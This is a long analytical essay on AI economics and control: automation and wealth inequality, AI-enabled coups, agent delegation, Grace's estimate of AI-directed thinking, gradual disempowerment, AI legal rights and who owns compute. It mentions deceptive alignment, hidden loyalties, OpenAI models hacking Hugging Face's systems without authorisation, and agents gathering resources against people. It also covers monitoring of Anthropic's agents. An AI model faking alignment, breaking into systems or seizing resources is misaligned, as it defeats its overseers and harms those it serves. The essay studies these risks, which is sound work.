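Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel look much further ahead, starting from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn better returns, so inequality grows until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the supply of workers limited production, extra equipment lowered its owners' returns and raised wages. Robots that don't need workers would remove this check on inequality.

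The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

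But people don't own the same mix of assets. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own home. A cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy and sits on little land, whereas the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income figure might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved and earned returns at the same rate. If the rich saved at a higher rate or earned higher returns, it would keep rising.

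Large investors might do better than small savers partly because they have more access to private companies. The share of American corporate capital that belongs to private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small savers mostly can't invest in those companies during their fastest growth. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, but only after years of growth that benefited earlier investors. The founders and first employees of such companies now get some of the gains too, which allows new fortunes to overtake old ones. If AI systems founded the companies, only investors would gain.

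Inheritance would also matter more. Most people now start adult life with little and build up savings from their wages, and poor countries catch up with rich ones by putting their workers to better use. Neither would work if labour hardly mattered. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to put their money in trusts that stop their descendants spending it. Their argument is about relative positions, and they accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms.

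Suppose two families have no income from work. One has a fortune of 100 and the other has 10. The richer family earns 10% a year on its wealth and spends 1% of it, so its fortune grows by 9% a year. The poorer family earns 8% and spends 3%, so its fortune grows by 5%. After 30 years the richer family has 100 × 1.09³⁰, or 1,327, and the poorer one has 10 × 1.05³⁰, or 43. The richer family started with 10 times as much as the poorer one and now has about 31 times as much.

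| Change to the example | Richer family after 30 years | Poorer family after 30 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,327 | 43 | 31 to 1 |
| Poorer family also earns 10%, but still spends 3% | 1,327 | 76 | 17 to 1 |
| Poorer family also saves 1 a year from wages | 1,327 | 110 | 12 to 1 |
| Both fortunes grow 4 points more slowly | 432 | 13 | 32 to 1 |
| Richer family's fortune goes to three heirs, the poorer family's to one | 442 each | 43 | 10 to 1 |
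| Richer family pays a yearly tax of 3.7% of its wealth | About 430 | 43 | 10 to 1 |

If the poorer family saves 1 a year from its wages, a tenth of what it started with, the gap nearly stops widening. Competition that lowers everyone's returns doesn't narrow the gap. It helps only if it removes the richer family's advantage, for instance by opening private companies to small investors. Losing two-thirds of the fortune on a bad investment has the same effect as dividing it among three heirs. The tax would have to take 44% of each year's growth to hold the ratio at 10 to 1, even if the richer family didn't move its money abroad.

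The example also takes the growth of the whole economy for granted. If rich families owned half of all wealth, and their half grew by 9% a year while total wealth grew by 3%, they would own everything in about 12 years, and their wealth could then grow no faster than the total. The gap can keep widening for decades only if automation makes the whole economy grow much faster than it does now, or if the families start with a small share of total wealth.

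### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but extreme to claim that it will reach 100%. The share reaches 100% only if machines can perfectly replace people at everything, or if the stock of machines keeps growing without limit. For the stock to keep growing, every new machine must earn enough to satisfy savers, however many machines already exist. If a $100 machine loses $30 of its value in a year because a better model comes out, and savers want $3 for waiting, the machine has to earn $33 that year. If new machines earn less than savers require, perhaps because land has run short, the stock stops growing and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

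Obsolescence limits the owners' share of income less than it seems to. Machines lose value that fast only when the next ones are much better for the money, which also makes the next ones more attractive to buy. Land and energy are better reasons to doubt that owners will receive all income. The difference between 80% and 100% could matter a lot for political power, because workers who earn the remaining fifth still do something that employers need.

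Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht answers that savers who insist on a certain return after tax will invest in fewer machines, and that workers who still need machines will then earn less. This objection is good while wages still matter, but it weakens as wages shrink. The economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead, because he thinks people should care about unequal spending, not unequal wealth.

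In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Holden's reply and adds that in an economy that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. He says he wouldn't mind if somebody else owned a galaxy, but he worries that wealth buys power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets. Graham still thinks this is true of most of them, but says he can no longer claim it of them all.

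Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to reward hard work and because people regard inherited wealth as less deserved. Mowshowitz doubts that voters will stay in charge once they no longer matter to the economy or the army.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Owners might be able to seize power before their wealth has compounded. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country. Until now, doing this has required soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom could refuse. The Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems replaced soldiers, officials and engineers, a head of government or the leaders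 of an AI company would need far fewer accomplices. They might build systems that obeyed only them, perhaps with a loyalty that nobody else could detect, or they might have much better AI than anyone who tried to stop them.

Drago and Laine argue that fewer people would have to agree before an army acted, but that software can enforce limits on an army more strictly than custom does. If a system fires only with the approval of three separate officials, a general can't pressure it into firing without them. But anyone who can edit the software could remove that requirement. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties.

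A coup also needs physical force, and robots are developing far more slowly than software, so for some years a small group would still depend on human soldiers and on the engineers who keep the power running. It would also face rivals with capable AI of their own, unless one company or government had a large lead. These obstacles make an early coup of this kind unlikely in a country with several strong AI companies and a loyal army, but they offer less protection in a country where the leader already controls the companies and the army.

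Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they can do damage, even if nobody needs their work. A commenter under their essay replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten data centres, and that a state with reason to fear its population would watch it closely or want it smaller. The reply is convincing, but Trammell and Patel also make a better suggestion. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, people started going to the gym. A society could likewise deliberately maintain its citizens' political power, through its laws and armed forces, once work no longer did so as a side effect. This would be easier to start while employers and governments still needed those citizens.

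Mowshowitz's more basic objection, which also applies to Drago and Laine's best case, is that these arguments assume people will go on owning the machines and the machines will respect their ownership. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and the property law of 2025.

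## The case that AI agents will direct the thinking themselves

A company could own the chips and the model and still not determine what the thinking is for, because AI agents resemble a hired manager more than a machine like a lathe. A manager chooses most of the steps, and the owner sees only a few of them. Grace fears that agents will use much of the thinking for goals of their own. Others expect people to lose control of it more slowly, by handing one decision after another to systems that do roughly what their operators ask.

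### Why companies want agents

A route planner can find the quickest road to a warehouse, but a person has to notice that stock is low, order more and chase late deliveries. Companies want to hand the whole job to AI, and many already do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often with "full task delegation". Anthropic has since found that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

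However, an agent that fixes a bug on request may have no goal beyond fixing it. Grace treats agency as a spectrum, from a rock, which has none, to a perfect planner, which foresees all the consequences of every possible action and always picks the best one. People are somewhere in the middle, with real but not very consistent goals, and she would start to worry about a system roughly as agentic as a person.

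She thinks demand pushes AI towards the middle of this range but no further. A couple who hire a wedding planner want someone who can choose flowers and music without constant instructions, but they don't want the planner to repair a family feud to improve the seating plan. One reader of her talk replied that people keep such jobs narrow only because they doubt the planner's other abilities, and that they would ask a good enough planner simply to make their lives better. This is a fair point about trust, and it suggests that buyers will give agents wider jobs as the agents become more reliable, though even a brilliant planner can disagree with the couple about what a better life is.

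Agents might also appear even if no one asks for them. Developers search for software that performs well and understand little of what they find, so if agents are good at getting things done, the search may produce one. Models also learn by copying people, who are agents, so they may learn to act as agents too. And a system with consistent goals wastes less effort undoing its own work, which might help it outcompete others. Grace finds all of these arguments ambiguous and thinks the one about demand is the best.

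### The problem of delegation

Economists call the difficulty with managers the principal-agent problem. One party acts for another, and their interests differ slightly. Employers respond with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but none of these can be easily applied to AI.

A bonus works because the manager wants money. Training similarly strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in a model, but it doesn't show the developer which goal produced that behaviour. Suppose an insurer trains an agent on 10,000 old claims and rewards it for matching a senior assessor's decisions. The resulting agent might be trying to settle claims correctly or to please the assessor. Agents with these two goals could agree on all 10,000 claims and then behave differently on the first one where the assessor has made a mistake.

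A worse possibility is what researchers call deceptive alignment. A system that understood it was in training and wanted to keep running would do what the trainers rewarded, whatever its other goals were. More training wouldn't correct those goals because the system's behaviour would already look right. Grace called this an important argument that she didn't understand very well. Deceptive alignment requires a system that knows a lot about its own situation and cares about what happens after the current task. Such a system would probably also know a lot about what people want, but it wouldn't necessarily want the same things.

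AI agents are hard to supervise because they do so much work. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review and passing about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in a thousand. This implies that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that the system sends a person about one in every one to two million.

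So machines do nearly all the supervising. That may be enough if most transcripts are harmless, but none of these figures measures how much the monitors missed. The ratio could also become more extreme. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If all 100 people spent an eight-hour day checking that work, each would have about five minutes for one worker's daily output in the first case and about 29 seconds in the second.

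In one way, an AI agent is easier to dismiss than an employee, because a company can stop it in seconds, with no notice period. But if the company runs 30,000 copies of a model that has a fault, removing one copy doesn't help, because the rest have the same fault. It has to stop all the work or accept the fault until it can train a replacement.

### Grace's estimate

In her 2023 talk, Grace tried to estimate how much machine thinking would go towards bad futures. She meant futures in which people don't get to bring about what they hope for, whether or not AI kills anyone. All her inputs were guesses. She left out human thinking because she expected machines eventually to do far more thinking than people.

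She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents, and that they would keep half of their thinking for their own goals, because they would have to spend the rest on whatever people wanted from them. The other 72% would be tools, and she guessed that agents would somehow get control of 20% of the tools' thinking. The share under AI direction is then

0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.14 + 0.144 = 0.284

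or 28.4%. If half of the agents' goals are bad, about 14% of machine thinking works towards bad futures, which is the figure on Grace's slides. The table changes two of the guesses, first separately and then together.

| Guesses | Under AI direction | Towards bad futures |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's own | 28.4% | 14.2% |
| 80% of systems are agents | 44% | 22% |
| Agents capture none of the tools' thinking | 14% | 7% |
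| Both changes | 40% | 20% |

Nearly tripling the number of agents adds only eight points to the total, because in Grace's version agents already control some of the tools' thinking. If they controlled half of it, the number of agents would make no difference.

Grace's slides call the share of systems "a rough proxy" for the share of thinking, but it now looks like a poor one. Bai and colleagues found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a software problem as a conversation about code did. If one job in a hundred went to such an agent and the rest to conversations, agents would use 92% of all tokens. But today's coding agents probably keep far less than half of their thinking for themselves. If agents did 92% of the thinking but kept only 5% of it, and Grace's other guesses stayed the same, about 3% would go towards bad futures.

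Her guess that half of the goals are bad is also hard to check. Even harmless goals can conflict when resources are limited. Someone who wants cupcakes at a party and someone who wants live music can agree until they have to share a $200 budget. Similarly, an agent that wanted as much as possible of something innocent would want resources that people need. But many goals are small. When Grace wanted a green card, she thought that being cleverer would help her get one faster, not that it would lead her to take over the world first. The usual reply is that agents with long-term goals gather resources while others don't, so the agents with long-term goals may be the ones that matter in fifty years.

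She gives less weight to the argument that an AI's values are almost bound to be bad because so many values are possible. There are also a great many ways to arrange metal, and people still make cars. AI could already draw a more accurate human face than she could, so it might learn her values better than she could write them down.

An average of 14% could hide some much worse cases. If half of the thinking went toward bad goals in a quarter of possible worlds, and 2% did in the rest, the average would still be 14%. Grace therefore made a fuller model with a range for each guess, and found that more thinking went toward bad goals than good ones in 27% of the worlds it produced. This can happen even when less than half of all thinking goes toward bad goals, because people spend much of their thinking on things that make little difference to the long-term future, such as what to have for lunch.

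She then lowered the 27% to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would interfere with each other, and because money and property matter as well as thinking. Other scenarios brought her total to 19%, and she warned that she might change it the next day.

### Whether the side with more thinking wins

If bad goals win only in worlds where they have more thinking behind them, Grace's reduction implies that they win in two-thirds of those worlds. Her two reasons for the reduction deserve more attention than she had time to give them.

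Suppose twenty AI agents each control 2% of all thinking and each want something different, while people who want a good future control 15%. Together the agents control 40%, but these people control far more than any single agent. That advantage helps them only if the agents don't first combine against people and settle their differences later. The agents may not have differences, because a few laboratories make the leading models, and a million agents could be copies of one model.

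Money and property may matter more than a lead in thinking. Under the CES formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a side with 100 times as much thinking as its rival but only a third of the physical resources produces about a third less than its rival. With an elasticity of 2, it produces 28 times as much. Output isn't the same as power, but the example shows that a lead in thinking could be decisive or almost useless, depending on how well thinking can replace land, machines and electricity, all of which people currently own.

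The 2023 guesses put more than 70% of machine thinking under human direction. Agents would end up directing most of it, as Grace feared in her 2026 essay, only if people delegated much more than she had assumed or agents had a way to acquire property.

### Losing direction without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to the same result that doesn't require AI with bad goals. People could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. They have also always needed people to function, so they have worked less well when they neglected people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that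 didn't need people.

A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they work. If machines do the work, those customers have less to spend, and companies produce for whoever has the money instead. Companies would also let AI choose their investments, suppliers and staff, because a firm that waited for human approval might lose business to one that didn't. Owners who can't follow the AI's decisions, and whose companies do worse each time they overrule it, will probably stop overruling it. This argument goes further than Drago and Laine's, in which the owners stay in charge.

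Culture has depended on people too, since only people could spread ideas. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without being useful to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

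They mostly agree with Drago and Laine about the state, but they also discuss the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most of it, citizens and the politicians who passed the laws would need AI to find out what the rules were.

A fix in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money, but they depend on the state more than before, while the state depends on them less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a narrower version of the problem, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. Its remedy is to manage how AI spreads and make sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as only part of the answer, because people whose needs are met can still have no say.

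People could end up rich but irrelevant. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until even necessities are hard to afford.

How quickly this happens depends on how much requiring human approval slows a firm's growth. Suppose firms that let AI decide start with a tenth of the market and grow by 8% a year, while firms that insist on approval grow by 3%. The first group takes 46 years to catch up. At 20% a year, it takes 14. But if unapproved decisions lose firms as much money as approval would have cost them, the first group has no advantage and doesn't gain market share. Kulveit and colleagues assume that oversight will be a serious handicap, which is plausible for trading shares but much less so for running a hospital.

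### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories leave out resistance. In his view, they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. Society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas people have usually resisted technologies that threatened them. He borrows an image from a history of warfare to argue that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

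Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If enough people believe that AI will soon make them powerless, they may strike, elect different governments or turn against AI companies. He calls such a sudden break a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, because the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinions. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička is right that they say little about conflict, and his objection is strongest for the early years, when employers and armies still need the people who might refuse to cooperate.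 The slide is therefore not inevitable, though the conflict could still end badly.

Events in 2026 lend some support to both sides. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower development, and President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Jedlička expects this sort of open dispute. Yet Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside review described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

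### Whether agents could own property

At present an AI system can't own anything or keep what it earns, which is part of the reason Grace lowered her estimate.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to change this for the sake of human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that people and powerful AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to fighting each other. In an invented example, each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side always gets one more point by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

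They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. They would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over certain injuries. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that companies and states, which aren't human, already have rights like these. The rights would allow a long series of small trades that benefit both sides. If trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, each side gets 5, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4.

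But in this example a side that expects an attack should still attack, since 1 is better than 0. Trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, and small deals help mainly because they let each side build trust without risking much. The gains from trade also have to last. If people eventually have little that an AI wants to buy, and trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 and attacking is worthwhile again. In Restrepo's model, human work always keeps some value but becomes a tiny part of what a vast AI economy uses.

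Another objection is that, even if rights made violent conflict less likely, they could increase the risk that people lose control peacefully. An agent with no family to support could save everything it earned, rent more chips to run more copies of itself, and bid against people for land. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, lists AI systems that "effectively own themselves" among the ways people might lose power.

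*Consider granting AIs freedom* recommends rights much like an adult's, including self-ownership, for AI agents that ask for autonomy. It presents this as an alternative to AI control, which is research into stopping untrustworthy systems from escaping or getting round safety measures. While people can still reliably contain an agent, they have little to gain from a peace treaty with it. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to agents that could do serious damage and can keep a bargain, and by the time such agents exist, people may no longer be in a strong position to negotiate.

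Giving AI systems legal rights would also raise practical difficulties. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one signs a contract, it isn't clear which copy has to honour it. The owners of AI companies would probably oppose such rights, since income that Claude kept would not go to Anthropic's shareholders. But AI might control property even without rights. A company can already own land, sign contracts and sue, and if its directors approve whatever their AI system recommends, the system directs the company's wealth.

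### How much people had delegated by late 2026

The most specific figures come from Anthropic, which published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

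Anthropic rated itself, using internal records such as messages between staff. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators check figures like these. The rise is so steep that the ratings would have to be very wrong for nothing to have really changed. But "leads" is slightly misleading because, although Claude chooses more of the steps than it did in February, the staff still choose the tasks and can reject the results.

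METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It followed an 11-week investigation, and the Indian Express summarises its findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, three times the figure Cunningham and colleagues already considered too high. People remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

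Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could help other developers go faster, and accepted that the omissions make METR's work harder to verify.

The laboratories' agents have also done things that nobody had authorised. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could still stop the training, so it had not lost control of its systems altogether, but it discovered the break-in only after it had happened.

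## Who owns, rents and directs machine thinking today

The AI agents that Anthropic uses internally run mostly on other companies' chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far rented nearly all their computing power, some of it from companies that also compete with them.

### Five large owners

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s, even if it is less useful than that in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. This implies a world total of about 20 million, from which the other shares in the table are calculated. The capacities of the other four American companies are also Epoch AI's estimates,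 as reported by longform.social.

| Owner | Capacity at the end of 2025, in millions of H100s | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | Nearly 5 | About 24% |

Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It infers these figures from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates, and can't fully break down the last row. Its *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors may own part of a data centre that the table credits to one company, or lenders may have a claim on it.

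China's share is uncertain because the 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought in over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, which would add roughly a tenth to the Chinese total if they were all H100s. An earlier Epoch AI count, for May 2025, also put China far behind, with 15% compared with about three-quarters for the United States. That count used different data and grouped large clusters of chips by location, regardless of who owned them.

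By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 99 large AI data centres, tracked through satellite images and permits. Together they have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100 chips, more than all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Huawei's Horinger site in China has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

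Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, but the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American, so the list is a poor basis for ranking countries.

### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI used the most, the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory with 1 million and SpaceX's with 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

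The five together used about 6 million, or roughly 30% of the world total. Companies used much of the rest to choose adverts and answer searches, or rented it to other customers. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

Microsoft owned about twice as much computing power as OpenAI used, yet Epoch considers Microsoft's own laboratory much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Moore's claim that whoever controls the data centre controls how AI gets applied therefore fits Google better than Microsoft. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and runs the search engine in which many people use them. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, so it earns money from a rival's success and could hinder that rival.

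### One chip from maker to user

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to Oracle, which installs it in a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and rents it to OpenAI. A bank pays OpenAI for a model to answer its customers' questions, and one of those customers asks about a mortgage. Each party has some power over what happens:

| Party | How it can refuse | How it can reprice | How it can redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
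| Nvidia | Sell the chip to someone else | Charge more for the next chip | Very little after the sale |
| Oracle | Decline to renew the lease | Raise the rent at renewal | Give the chip to another tenant |
| OpenAI | Cut off the bank or block some requests | Change the price per token | Retrain the model, or use the chip for research |
| The bank | Limit what the assistant will discuss | Charge customers for the service | Rewrite the instructions or change models |
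| The customer | Stop using the assistant | Threaten to move to another bank | Rephrase the question |

Nvidia has most of its power before it sells its chips, Oracle has to wait for the lease to run out, and OpenAI can change the model at any time. The bank's power is the hardest for the customer to notice. If the bank tells the assistant to mention the bank's mortgages first, the customer may never learn about the instruction.

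The bank is better protected against its cloud provider than against the model's developer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic itself, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A bank that falls out with one cloud company can therefore use the same model through another. But it can't keep using a closed model after the developer retires it, and Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027.

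### Capital spending in 2026

The big owners are buying much more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their forecasts of capital spending for the year:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
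| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The technology giants spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of it goes on chips and data centres, though not all of it is for AI, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. After the quarter's investment, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined cash shortfall of $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

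The same article reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, more than any of the four expects to spend this year. If SpaceX can raise the money, the ownership table could look quite different next year.

Few other companies could build at this scale. At the construction costs Krugman cites, a site with as much power as Colossus 2 would cost roughly $50 billion. Even the present owners are borrowing heavily. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Lenders therefore have a growing stake in whether the owners can sell this machine thinking.

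### Who can use which models

Far more people use machine thinking than own any of it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Alphabet says Gemini has reached a billion users, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

Each user's share of the computing power is small. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve customers. Half of its capacity at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100s for around a billion people, or one chip for every 1,150 people. Businesses that run agents use far more than this average, so most people get less. Their share is enough to answer a few questions a day, but far too little to keep an AI working for them all the time.

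People who don't pay also tend to get weaker models, or get the strongest ones later. On 13 October, Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company's new frontier model was available "for everyone", but it required a subscription costing either $20 or at least $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Developers could also pay by the token. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

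The table shows what a business would pay in December 2026 for a job that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000, at the list prices TecAdmin and Engadget give and without any discounts:

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $2.50 |
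| Qwen4-Max, from Alibaba | $1.50 / $4.50 | $1.73 |

A small firm can afford any of these models for an occasional job, but not for thousands of jobs a day. Demand is moving towards the more expensive models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that the average business user's weekly requests to its strongest models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while their requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a firm that can afford only the cheaper models may be at a growing disadvantage.

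### Models that money can't buy

Some models are available only to approved users. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and has the same price, but it has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has verified and, through a security product, to its large business customers.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for hacking. The ordinary GPT-6 Astra refuses some requests from security researchers. In November OpenAI launched a version for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it is trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Companies that want it must prove their identity and pass a review of their planned use, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Individual researchers need an invitation, identity checks and a physical security key.

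The restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, is not much more capable than Astra. It solved all 11 attack scenarios in one outside test, against 8 for Astra, but on a set of 288 harder challenges it solved 90 and Astra solved 96. The main difference between the two, as between Mythos and Fable, is which requests they refuse. A laboratory can therefore widen or narrow access by changing its rules, without building anything new.

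OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses its cyber tools. All of these are allies or partners of the United States, and in practice a private company is deciding which governments get early help with their defences. These users are small beside the big platforms. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Google says its models process 32 billion a minute, a rate that would cover NATO's monthly use in under ten minutes.

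Some restrictions on access are temporary. Google first gave Argon only to vetted partners, who were forbidden to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Two weeks later, anyone could pay to use it. The limits on hacking and biology have lasted longer, and Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber were still restricted when they came out in November.

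### What laboratories keep for themselves

The strongest models may not be available to customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. The proof would need checking, and anonymous employees may exaggerate, but it would be surprising if companies that release a new model every few months had nothing better in testing.

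AI laboratories also keep much of their computing power for their own use. In 2025 OpenAI used half of its capacity to serve customers and the other half for research and training, so a few thousand employees had about as much computing power as a billion users. Anthropic kept an even larger share for itself in the first half of 2026.

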